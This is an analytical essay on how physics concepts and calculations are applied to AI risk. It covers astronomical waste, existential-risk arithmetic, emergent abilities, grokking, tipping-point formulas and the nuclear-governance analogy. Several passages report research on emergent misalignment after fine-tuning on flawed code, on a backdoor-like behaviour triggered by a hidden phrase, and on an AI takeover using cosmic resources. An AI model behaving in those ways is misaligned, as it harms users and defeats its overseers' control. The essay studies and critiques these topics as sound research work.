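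$$\frac{10^{13}\times10^{42}}{10^{17}}=10^{38}.$$

If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives, or 10<sup>29</sup> a second by Bostrom's rounding. He also gave an estimate for readers who doubt that minds can run on computers. If each star supports ten billion ordinary people, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

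Bostrom concluded from these figures that safety matters far more than speed, although they seem to call for the fastest possible progress. Suppose a civilisation could use the stars for a billion years. Starting 10 million years late would lose 1 per cent of that time. A 1 per cent chance of extinction would mean the same average loss, because extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years, far longer than anyone proposes to delay AI. According to *astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry, writers now mostly use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand, although Bostrom meant the loss from delay.

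The conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, which counts only people who are alive now or will be born anyway. If none of them will live to see space settled, each of the six billion people then alive would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He thought this terrible but comparable to poverty and disease. If advanced technology could keep them alive indefinitely, developing it quickly would also matter, because some people would die before it arrived.

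The two views give very different answers about how long to delay AI. About 60 million people die each year, and 1 per cent of the present population is about 83 million. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all deaths, then on the person-affecting view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of less than a year and a half. This comparison is crude because it counts deaths and ignores how many years each person loses, but no refinement would bring the justified delay near 10 million years.

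### What a civilisation could reach

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so most galaxies are already too far away for anything we send to reach them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates the limit. Let *a*(*t*) be the size of space at time *t* relative to its size today. Light that leaves the Earth now can reach galaxies whose present distance is at most

$$r=c\int_{\text{now}}^{\infty}\frac{dt}{a(t)}.$$

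In the far future, distances between galaxies will double about every 12 billion years. If they were already growing at that rate, the limit would be 12/ln 2, or 17.3 billion light years. Space is currently expanding a little faster, which reduces the limit to 16.5 billion. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, roughly 5 per cent of the observable universe's total. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field are beyond it. We can see those galaxies only as they were long ago.

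The region shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, a loss of some three galaxies, so losing 1 per cent of it would take 50 million years. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by even one part in five billion. This supports Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed, using better cosmology. However, the limit assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, stays constant. If it weakened enough, there would be no limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach. Ord reports that measurements are consistent with constant dark energy to within about 10 per cent.

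Travelling that far would take surprisingly little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, imagined dismantling Mercury to build a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. A square kilometre of solar panels would power the first mining, and each batch of collectors would power the next, so the work would take 31 years. The swarm would then launch two probes at each of 760 million galaxies, at 80 per cent of the speed of light. Each probe would weigh 15 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel for slowing down, and would carry a machine able to build copies of itself. The launches need 1.37 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules. If the swarm captures a third of the Sun's 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts and the launchers waste half of that, the time required is

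$$\frac{1.37\times10^{30}}{\tfrac12\times\tfrac13\times3.8\times10^{26}}\approx21{,}600\text{ seconds}=6\text{ hours}.$$

The calculation uses textbook physics for the kinetic energy, but the mass of the copying machine is a guess. Armstrong and Sandberg chose 30 grams partly because an acorn weighing one gram can build an oak tree. They also gave a cautious alternative of 500 tonnes, based on a 1980 design, which would increase the time from six hours to 11,400 years. Even an error of that size in the mass, a factor of 17 million, hardly affects their conclusion, because 11,400 years is very short compared with the age of a galaxy. But the estimate assumes that somebody can build such a machine.

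### Which inputs are physics

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* extended his calculation from one supercluster to the whole reachable universe. He also argued that an AI with almost any goal could use these resources, so the calculation is also an estimate of how much a badly aligned system might try to take.

| Input | Figure | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Stars within reach | Up to 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | The expansion of space; probes that travel at 99% of the speed of light |
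| Operations per second for each star | 10<sup>47</sup> | The light of a star like the Sun; computers that come close to the Landauer limit |
| Time available | 10<sup>18</sup> seconds | How long stars shine |
| Operations per second for each mind | 10<sup>17</sup> | Estimates of the brain's computing; minds that can run on computers |

Multiplying the first three numbers gives about 10<sup>85</sup> operations. Dividing that by the fourth, and by the three billion seconds in a century, gives more than 10<sup>58</sup> lives. Bostrom's estimate without computer minds was about 10<sup>35</sup> lives.

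Physicists know the Sun's output well, and the expansion of space well enough to estimate how many lives the future could hold. The speed of the probes matters more. In Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, launching at 50 instead of 99 per cent of the speed of light cuts the number of reachable galaxies by a factor of 36. But two assumptions from outside physics, which astronomical observation can't settle, matter far more. Whether a computer can have a mind changes the number of lives by 23 orders of magnitude, and whether possible people count changes it by about 25 more, from 10<sup>35</sup> to the eight billion people now alive.

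An asteroid that killed everyone would leave the stars unused, whereas an AI that took over might use all of them. Counting an AI takeover as a total loss therefore requires judging that whatever the AI did with the stars would be worth nothing.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Physicists did find a mistake in one part of this literature. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, called the Landauer limit, is proportional to temperature, so computing should take less energy in a colder place. Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps empty space at 2.7 kelvin, and it cools as space expands. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculated that it will stop cooling in about 1.4 trillion years, at roughly 10<sup>−30</sup> of its present temperature. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could apparently do 10<sup>30</sup> times as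 much computing. They suggested that older civilisations have already spread through space and are now dormant, which would explain why we see no sign of them. They called this aestivation, which means sleeping through a hot season.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, showed that a civilization gains nothing by waiting. Before replying, they confirmed with Sandberg that their summary of the argument was fair.

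Erasing a bit moves entropy out of the computer, and Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that it must go into the background radiation. But today's universe is full of matter that hasn't reached a common temperature, such as hot stars and cold gas, and this matter can absorb entropy too. Take two blocks of matter at temperatures *T*<sub>1</sub> and *T*<sub>2</sub>, each of which needs *C* joules to warm by one degree. An ideal engine running between them can erase bits until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

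$$\frac{C}{k\ln2}\,\ln\frac{(T_1+T_2)^2}{4\,T_1T_2}.$$

The sky's temperature isn't in the formula, so a colder sky doesn't help. Waiting would be useful only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought it to a single temperature. Until then it has a reason to hurry, because stars it doesn't control are using up the temperature differences it needs.

The correction removed a factor of 10<sup>30</sup> but did not change Bostrom's totals, because he had not relied on waiting to compute. Two years later, Ord still described computing in the distant future as apparently the most efficient plan and mentioned the objection in a footnote.

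### Whether the risk would stay low

A vast future is worth protecting only if people are likely to survive long enough to have it. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines Bostrom's 2013 claim that, if humanity stays on Earth and 10<sup>16</sup> lives are to come over a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The multiplication is correct, since 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> is 10<sup>8</sup>. But to have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need to get its risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk nearer 20 per cent, so this seemingly tiny cut would require making every century about 100,000 times safer.

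*High risk, low reward*, which makes the fuller version of this criticism, uses a simple model. Suppose each century of human life has value *v* and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is

$$V=v\left[(1-r)+(1-r)^2+\dots\right]=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, the future is worth four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, raises that to five. If the risk is 1 per cent, the same change raises the value from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century whatever the level of risk, because people saved now face the same danger again later.

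The gain becomes very large only if the present is an unusually dangerous period and the risk then falls and stays low. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century and people cut this century's figure to 18. The cut is worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to one in a thousand a century, but less than half a century if the danger lasts twenty centuries before the same drop.

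Settling space makes the total even more sensitive to later risk. The number of stars inside a growing sphere rises as the cube of time, so the expected value of expansion varies roughly as 1/*r*<sup>4</sup>, where *r* is the yearly risk. Halving that risk multiplies the value by about 16. Thorstad applies this to a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending to prevent extinction beats ordinary health spending if the later risk is below about 1.3 per cent a century. If settlers spend a thousand years developing each new planet before moving on, the later risk must be below 0.15 per cent a century.

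Expansion might lower the risk. Ord points out that a civilisation spread over many galaxies could survive the loss of any one of them. That is a good reason to expect less danger from asteroids or germs, but a hostile AI could travel as fast as the settlers. Some people expect a well-aligned superintelligence to manage the remaining dangers and so end the dangerous period. *High risk, low reward* sets that argument aside as too large for one paper. It is the most important argument for AI safety, and it depends on how such a system would behave, which we can't learn from cosmology.

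*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that the criticism works only for someone almost certain that the risk will never fall close to zero. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk drops to one in a million per century after this one. The future is then worth about a million centuries if that happens, or 10,000 on average. Cutting this century's risk by two percentage points is worth 2 per cent of that, or 200 centuries. The arithmetic is sound, and few people could defend a probability much below 1 per cent, but nearly all of the 200 centuries come from an outcome that is given only a 1 per cent chance.

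### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

If an unlikely outcome is valuable enough, it can outweigh everything else in an expected-value calculation. With 10<sup>58</sup> lives at stake, a 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> chance of saving them is worth as much as saving 100 million people for certain. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let such chances decide what we do. Nobody can distinguish a probability of 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> from zero, or know whether an action raises the chance of survival by that much or lowers it.

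Ignoring every small probability isn't a satisfactory answer either. If a million engineers can each remove a one in a million chance of disaster, that rule would excuse each of them from acting, though together they could prevent a nearly certain disaster. A reasonable compromise is to act on small probabilities when evidence supports them, as it does for plane crashes, and to distrust those that someone has chosen only because the payoff is enormous.

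The case for AI safety doesn't depend on counting enormous numbers of future people if the risk this century is substantial. Carlsmith's revised estimate of the risk was more than 10 per cent by 2070. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would mean over 800 million expected deaths among people alive today, or 83 million for each percentage point of risk. Thorstad cites an estimate that charities can save a life with about $5,000 of mosquito nets. At that price, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth about $415 billion.

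This version makes AI safety one urgent cause among several, but it can't justify putting the reduction of extinction risk before everything else, as Bostrom's total seems to. It also depends entirely on the estimate of the risk. By the same reasoning, someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million would pay only about $40 million to eliminate it, and would have to count future lives to justify spending more.

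## When does a concept from physics explain AI behaviour, and when does it only name it?

AI researchers have borrowed vocabulary from physics as well as methods of calculation. Writers say that a model has gone through a phase transition, that a chatbot has reached a tipping point, or that entropy drives the growth of AI. A borrowed concept explains something if it refers to a measurable quantity and predicts a result that could have turned out otherwise, and it is only a label if it does neither.

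The physics of boiling passes this test. Boiling is a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's overall state as some condition varies smoothly. At sea level, water turns to steam at 100 °C and its density falls about 1,600-fold. Physicists can calculate how the boiling point depends on air pressure. They predict that water boils at about 70 °C on the summit of Everest, which a climber could test with a thermometer. Density is an order parameter here, a single number that shows which phase the system is in. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues note in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) that even physicists need intuition and prior knowledge to find a good order parameter.

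### More is different

In 1972 the physicist Philip Anderson published "More Is Different", an essay against the idea that only the study of particle laws is fundamental science. He accepted that all matter obeys those laws, but argued that large collections of particles behave in ways nobody could work out from the laws alone. He concluded that each level of size needs its own concepts. "Liquid" and "solid", for example, are concepts that don't apply to a single water molecule.

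Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, borrowed the title for a series of essays about AI in 2022. Like Yudkowsky, he used the example of a nuclear chain reaction, and he expected larger AI models to behave in qualitatively new ways. He thought engineers who only extrapolated from current systems would miss some of the dangers, so he wanted them to take thought experiments about future systems more seriously. This is reasonable advice, but it gives no way to predict which behaviours will appear or when.

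That year Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere collected cases that seemed to support Steinhardt. They called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and large ones had it. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until their training reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and then the scores rose sharply, even though the loss had been falling smoothly all along.

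In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the marker gives credit only when every digit is right, the score is

$$p^{5}.$$

As *p*, the chance of getting each digit right, rises from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, the score for getting all five right goes from 0.2 to 8 to 59 per cent. If each correct digit earned credit, the score would rise steadily. The Stanford researchers found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also chose a scoring rule that made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

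The original idea is still partly right. An all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A program for breaking into a computer, for example, either works or doesn't, so a danger can arrive suddenly even if the underlying skill grows smoothly. A smooth measure also helps forecasters only if they know which one to track. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, point out that researchers have no smooth and well-calibrated measure of alignment, so the Stanford remedy is hard to apply where safety researchers most need it.

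### Sudden generalisation

Some abrupt changes do have an identifiable cause inside the network. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI described small networks that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The networks memorised their training examples within about a thousand training steps. They kept failing on new examples for much longer, in one case for close to a million steps, and then quickly learned to solve them. The researchers called this grokking, and many people compared it to a phase transition.

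In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network they had trained to add on a clock with 113 hours. They found that it turned numbers into angles and added them by rotation. Deleting the few rotations it used ruined its answers, while deleting others did no harm. The researchers could then measure how much the network relied on these rotations during training, and found that this reliance grew gradually, long before scores on new examples jumped. The jump came once the training method, which penalises large parameters, had removed the memorised answers.

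Calling this a phase transition described the graph of test scores. The rotations explained the jump in those scores, giving researchers something to measure and a prediction about what would happen if they removed part of the network. Tracking the rotations also gave advance notice of the jump, which safety researchers would very much like to have for dangerous abilities. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to track only because they had already studied a network that had finished learning.

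### Looking for the point where a model goes wrong

Arnold and colleagues tried to find transitions without knowing the mechanism. They varied one condition, such as a number in the prompt, and compared the model's outputs just below and just above each value. One measure of the difference is

$$D=\tfrac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|,$$

where *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities of output *x* on the two sides. If a model answers "true" 10 per cent of the time on one side and 90 per cent on the other, and "false" the rest of the time, *D* is 0.8. A peak in *D* marks a transition.

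When Arnold and colleagues asked models whether a number was larger than 42, the output of two models with chat or instruction training changed abruptly at 42, as it should if they can put numbers in order. Models without that training showed no such change. When the prompt was only a number, the output of the Pythia models changed abruptly between the numbers 2020 and 2021, probably because their software stores numbers up to 2020 as one token and larger ones as two. The method can find an abrupt change without help, but someone still has to work out whether the cause is interesting.

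They also varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The smallest Pythia model showed three phases, with nearly fixed text below 0.02, sensible text up to about 0.5, and increasingly random text above that. Treating improbable text as having high energy, they found that the average energy sometimes fell as the temperature rose. This can't happen to an ordinary body in thermal equilibrium, because its heat capacity is proportional to the variance of its energy and so is never negative. The analogy was useful here because it was precise enough for a measurement to show it was wrong. It fails because a language model applies the temperature to one token at a time instead of to the whole text.

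For AI risk, the most important candidate for a phase transition is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot, meaning they trained it further, on code with hidden security flaws, and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch, two of the physicists behind the 2024 method, then set out to locate the point at which narrow fine-tuning produces broad misbehaviour, using order parameters. If developers could reliably recognise that point, they could stop training before reaching it.

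Another group had reported that the direction in which training was moving the model turned sharply when the model's answers changed. Rao and colleagues looked for the same turn in a model with 14 billion parameters, which they trained on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. They reproduced the misalignment and found a turn at about step 200 of the first stage, but the turn didn't coincide with the change in the model's answers or recur in the later stages.

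The researchers also nearly reported a false discovery. At first, 40 examples of sound advice seemed to cure the model and protect it from further bad training. But the sound answers happened to be much longer than the risky ones, and the protection disappeared once the researchers made the lengths similar.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a more gradual pattern. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the model's loss on the narrow training data fell. This doesn't rule out an abrupt change, since the loss can itself drop quickly during training. They also used a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answers would be afterwards, and could explain 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in harmfulness. That prediction could have failed, and calling the change a phase transition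 has not yet produced a comparable one.

### A formula for when a chatbot turns bad

*Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) offers a formula for the moment when a chatbot's answer turns from good to bad. Johnson and Huo both work in the physics department at George Washington University. The university's press office told journalists that the formula pinpoints that moment (*New Paper Explores Jekyll and Hyde Tipping Point in AI*, 2025).

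The formula describes one attention head, a component that decides how much each earlier token counts towards the next one. The head represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that works like an arrow. The dot product of two arrows is large when they are long and point the same way. Let **P** stand for the prompt, **G** for good content and **B** for bad content. After the prompt and *n* good words, the head forms a weighted sum that points in the direction of

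$$\mathbf c=e^{\mathbf P\cdot\mathbf G}\,\mathbf P+n\,e^{\mathbf G\cdot\mathbf G}\,\mathbf G.$$

The next word is good if **c**·**G** is larger than **c**·**B**, and bad otherwise. Setting the two equal gives the number of good words before the change:

$$n^{*}=e^{\mathbf P\cdot\mathbf G-\mathbf G\cdot\mathbf G}\;\frac{\mathbf P\cdot(\mathbf G-\mathbf B)}{\mathbf G\cdot(\mathbf B-\mathbf G)}.$$

The prompt pulls the answer towards good content, but every good word adds a small pull towards bad content, and eventually these small pulls outweigh the prompt's. This can happen only if **G**·**B** is larger than **G**·**G**, which requires the bad arrow, **B**, to be longer than the good one, **G**, so a head whose arrows were all the same length would never tip.

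Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, gave an example in which the formula yields 2.65, so the head produces three good words and then only bad ones. They also translated the theory into the language of magnetism, with tokens as spins, dot products as energies and attention weights as a thermal average. For a single head, this changed only the letters in the formula, so its predictions stayed the same.

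In the first paper, Johnson and Huo tested the formula only on the simplified head from which they had derived it. They wrote that because the formula is exact, it will always agree with a calculation of what the head does. The same is true of any correct algebra, so the agreement gave no evidence about chatbots.

In February 2026, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) tested the formula on six small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, using three loaded prompts for each. Johnson and Huo measured the arrows for good and bad content by averaging six sample phrases of each kind. In 16 of the 18 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether bad content would come at once or after a delay. But always guessing "at once" would have been right in 13 cases, and a rule with that success rate would get 16 or more right by luck about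 one time in eleven. The method also had trouble with negation, because the arrow for "The Earth is not flat" lies close to the arrow for "The Earth is flat".

In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) added a 12-billion-parameter model and reported 19 correct cases out of 21. They compared this with tossing a coin, which is easier to beat than always guessing "at once". All seven models were raw text predictors without a chatbot's safety training. The prompts asked whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people.

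Johnson and Huo then looked at the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, with more than 200,000 chatbot messages. Their theory implied that the share of bad content so far would predict the next message better than the length of the conversation, and it did. They had posted their formula eleven months before the logs came out. But if some users keep steering towards delusions and others don't, the share of bad messages will distinguish their conversations much better than length will. That would produce the same pattern without any competition between the model's internal vectors. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that this test used labels attached to the messages and didn't examine those vectors.

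People were already applying the formula well beyond these tests. George Washington University's *The Hidden Tipping Point Inside AI Medical Advice* (2026) used it to explain the risks of medical chatbots. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), a legal paper, retells a court case in which lawyers relied on precedents that ChatGPT had invented. It labels the stages of ChatGPT's answer with letters and describes the change from sound analysis to invention as crossing a threshold. The outcome was already known, and the letters don't show that this mechanism caused it.

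In July, Huo and Johnson published a version for many layers (Huo and Johnson, 2026, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*). They concede that the one-head model contained "massive over-simplifications" and that the theory doesn't cover every kind of failure. They also ran a more informative experiment on GPT-2, in which they switched off the mixing between tokens in one layer at a time. Layers that spread their attention over many tokens generally mattered more than layers that concentrated it on a few, which fits the theory. However, the experiment measured how the model falls into repeating itself, which is a much simpler failure than giving harmful advice.

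### Does entropy favour AI?

Effective accelerationists want people to develop AI as fast as possible, and some of them give a thermodynamic reason. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, used the pseudonym Beff Jezos when he helped found the movement in 2022. He and his co-author argued that the universe favours systems that capture more energy and turn more of it into heat. In their view, life and civilisation are such systems, and people should advance this process by building smarter machines.

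They drew on the work of Jeremy England, a physicist then at MIT, who in 2013 calculated the least heat that a living thing must give off when it copies itself. Suppose that a bacterium copies itself at a rate *g*, and that a copy spontaneously falls apart into its ingredients at a rate δ. The second law of thermodynamics then requires

$$\frac{Q}{kT}+\Delta S\;\ge\;\ln\frac{g}{\delta},$$

where *Q* is the heat released by one copying and Δ*S* is the change in the bacterium's own entropy, in units of *k*. The harder the copying is to reverse, the more entropy it must produce.

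This is only a lower bound, and it is very low. If copying is 10<sup>20</sup> times as fast as its reversal, the right-hand side is only 46. At room temperature that corresponds to about 2 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules, less than the energy of one particle of visible light. The bound doesn't show that whatever gives off more heat will spread, and giving off a lot of heat doesn't make something intelligent, as forest fires show. England later suggested that matter driven by an outside source of energy may tend to settle into arrangements that absorb it well. Simulated chemical systems sometimes behave this way, but that falls far short of establishing a law that favours data centres.

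The small scale of human energy use also counts against the argument. People use about 20 terawatts. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and turns it into heat whether or not anyone lives here, so civilisation adds less than one part in 5,000. Even if the universe did tend towards producing more heat, that would give us little reason to expect AI in particular.

A more plausible claim is that societies that use more energy tend to outcompete those that use less. Historians can test that, but it is about economics and war. Thermodynamics doesn't supply the evidence for it or show which kind of growth will win. Machines that had displaced people could use as much energy as a flourishing human civilisation, or more, so a complete loss of control might count as a success if judged by energy use. The movement's founding essay expressed no special loyalty to biological life.

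Even a real tendency in nature gives no reason to approve of where it leads. Every living body tends towards equilibrium with its surroundings, which it reaches by dying, and doctors aren't wrong to try to delay this. An argument from what happens to what people should want needs a premise about what is good, and physics doesn't supply one. A movement to promote the tendency would also be unnecessary if the tendency were irresistible.

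*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) uses thermodynamics for the opposite purpose and proposes to make AI safe through limits on information flow and entropy production. Fagan, who works in informatics at Edinburgh, defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system does per unit of information it irreversibly processes. The framework also includes a measure of consciousness and a possible origin for gravity.

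This definition names a quantity that somebody could in principle measure, but it doesn't supply the goal. Fagan's equation for useful work includes a term that selects the part relevant to the goal, and a person must decide what that part is. Limits on entropy have the same weakness. A chatbot gives off about as much heat writing a soup recipe as it does writing equally long instructions for making a poison. A cap on heat could restrict how much an AI does, but it couldn't separate helpful actions from harmful ones.

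### Describing a network at a chosen scale

Every description of a physical system leaves something out. Weather forecasters work with temperature and pressure and ignore the positions of individual molecules. Renormalisation is a family of methods for moving from a fine description to a coarser one and working out which details still matter.

Imagine a long row of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down and each tending to line up with its neighbours. Let *c* be the correlation between neighbours, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only by chance. Magnets two places apart have a correlation of *c*<sup>2</sup>. If we remove every second magnet, we get a coarser row of the same kind, in which the correlation between neighbours is

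$$c'=c^{2}.$$

Starting from 0.76 and repeating the step gives 0.58, 0.33, 0.11 and 0.01. Seen from far enough away, the magnets are independent, so the row as a whole can't be magnetic. This holds for any starting value below 1, and therefore at any temperature above absolute zero. Physicists call a detail irrelevant if its influence shrinks with each step, as the influence of *c*'s exact value does here, and relevant if it grows. In a three-dimensional block, the tendency to line up can grow with each step, which is why iron can be magnetic.

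Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, hope to do something similar for neural networks. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network does by breaking its internal activity into recognisable features. A coarse setting of one common tool might find a single feature for scientists, while a finer setting finds separate ones for Einstein and Turing. Every setting leaves some activity unexplained, and that activity might contain something dangerous. If researchers could prove that the leftover details are irrelevant in the physicist's sense, they would know that the coarse description captured everything important about the network's behaviour.

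To do that, they first need to know what counts as coarse. The atoms in a magnet have positions, so it is obvious which ones to group together, but the parts of a network have no such arrangement. One of the best candidates for a scale is the amount of noise in an image generator, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages, settling the broad shapes before the textures. A language model might have several scales, such as the topic of a document and the grammar of a sentence. Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that networks fit the theory strictly, and they warn that a badly chosen scale could make the description harder to understand. Their paper sets out a research programme that aims to provide the guarantees.

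Related methods from statistical mechanics have already produced predictions that experiments confirmed. In 2016 Samuel Schoenholz, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues studied networks with random parameters, as they are before training. They calculated how the difference between two similar inputs changes as it passes through the layers. If each layer multiplies the difference by χ, then after 100 layers it has changed by a factor of

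$$\chi^{100}.$$

With χ at 0.9, the difference between the inputs shrinks about 40,000-fold, and they become indistinguishable to the network. With χ at 1.1, it grows about 14,000-fold and the outputs become chaotic. Information about the inputs passes through the network only when χ is close to 1. The researchers predicted how deep a network could be before training failed, and their experimental results matched the prediction. In 2018 a related group used the theory to train a network with 10,000 layers. This phase transition has a measurable quantity, a calculated boundary and a prediction that experiments could have disproved.

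Greg Yang and colleagues showed in 2022 that an idealised limit can be useful. They worked out how a network's settings should change as the network grows towards infinite width, much as physicists treat a gas as having infinitely many molecules. This let them tune a model with 40 million parameters and transfer the settings to one with 6.7 billion.

Physics has also helped researchers predict what they would find inside a trained network. In 2024 Adam Shai, Paul Riechers, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues used a theory of how much an observer must remember about a process to predict it. They generated symbols from a simple machine with three hidden states. An ideal observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The theory predicted that these points would form a fractal. The team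 trained a small language model only to predict the next symbol, and found the same fractal in its internal activity.

These successes concern training and representation in simplified or controlled settings, and a safety guarantee would need much more. Statistical mechanics works best for typical behaviour, in which small disturbances average out. But a model can have a hidden behaviour, like the one planted in the work on alignment scaling laws, that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase. A tiny detail of the input then changes all the output that follows. Before anyone could safely ignore a network's fine details, they would have to prove that none of them could have such a large effect.

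## Why did these arguments carry weight, and what happened when physicists entered other fields?

Most politicians and newspaper readers can't check a scaling exponent or a calculation about entropy, so they judge such arguments partly by who makes them. Physicists have had unusual standing on dangerous technology since 1945, because they built the atomic bomb and then campaigned to control it. That history is a good reason to listen when they warn about a danger, but it is little help in judging whether their methods work outside physics. Their record in biology, network science and economics is better evidence on that question.

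### From the bomb to the open letter

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. After scientists discovered in 1938 that uranium could split, he asked his colleagues to stop publishing. A French team refused, but Fermi agreed to hold back measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, gave up on it, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Szilard also drafted the 1939 letter in which Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb. In July 1945, with Germany defeated, he and about seventy other Manhattan Project scientists petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before offering it detailed surrender terms, but the petition apparently never reached him.

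On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a warning that nuclear weapons could end the human species. Most of its eleven signatories were physicists. Einstein signed it days before he died, according to *Russell–Einstein Manifesto*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* that the warning is widely credited with inspiring the Pugwash conferences. These began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War.

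The physicists in this campaign contributed technical work as well as their reputations. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project and later ran Pugwash, worked out from measurements of the Castle Bravo fallout that the bomb was far dirtier than officials had admitted. In 1958, American, Soviet and other experts met in Geneva and designed a network of stations to detect nuclear tests. Governments could negotiate a test ban partly because physicists could tell them which violations would be detectable.

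The Future of Life Institute works in this tradition. In 2016, alongside its work on AI, it published a map of 1,100 nuclear targets from a 1956 American list and a timeline of wars that almost began by accident. It had already helped to organise a letter on autonomous weapons, which more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers signed, according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records. Robert Oppenheimer's grandson Charles signed a 2024 letter on nuclear weapons, AI and other threats, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Oppenheimer's Grandson Signs Letter Saying AI Threatens "Life on Earth"*. The headline identifies him only by his grandfather, though he runs a project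 on international cooperation.

These letters drew a lot of attention but had less effect on what companies did. Developers ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause and trained much stronger systems. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Where the nuclear comparison fits

In *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, Chehadé (2024) asks governments to let scientists shape the rules for AI as they did for nuclear energy, the internet and DNA research. OpenAI's leaders had written in May 2023 that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the UN secretary-general said the next month that he liked the idea.

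The IAEA's inspectors count and weigh nuclear material to check that countries aren't diverting it to weapons. They aim to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, have gone missing. The method works because plutonium is hard to make and nobody can copy it. Nuclear tests are also hard to hide. Seismometers detected North Korea's first test, in 2006, although its yield was less than a kiloton.

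Training a leading AI system resembles making plutonium in some ways. It requires huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few factories can produce, and data centres that use as much power as a city and are visible in satellite photographs. An agency could count the chips and inspect the data centres. As with nuclear weapons, rivals have a reason to race because each fears that the other will get there first.

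The comparison fails once training is over. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone. In February 2023 Meta gave the parameters of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them online. No inspector can recover every copy. A training run also gives off no signal that distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one, and the same model may write medical software for one user and code to attack a hospital for another.

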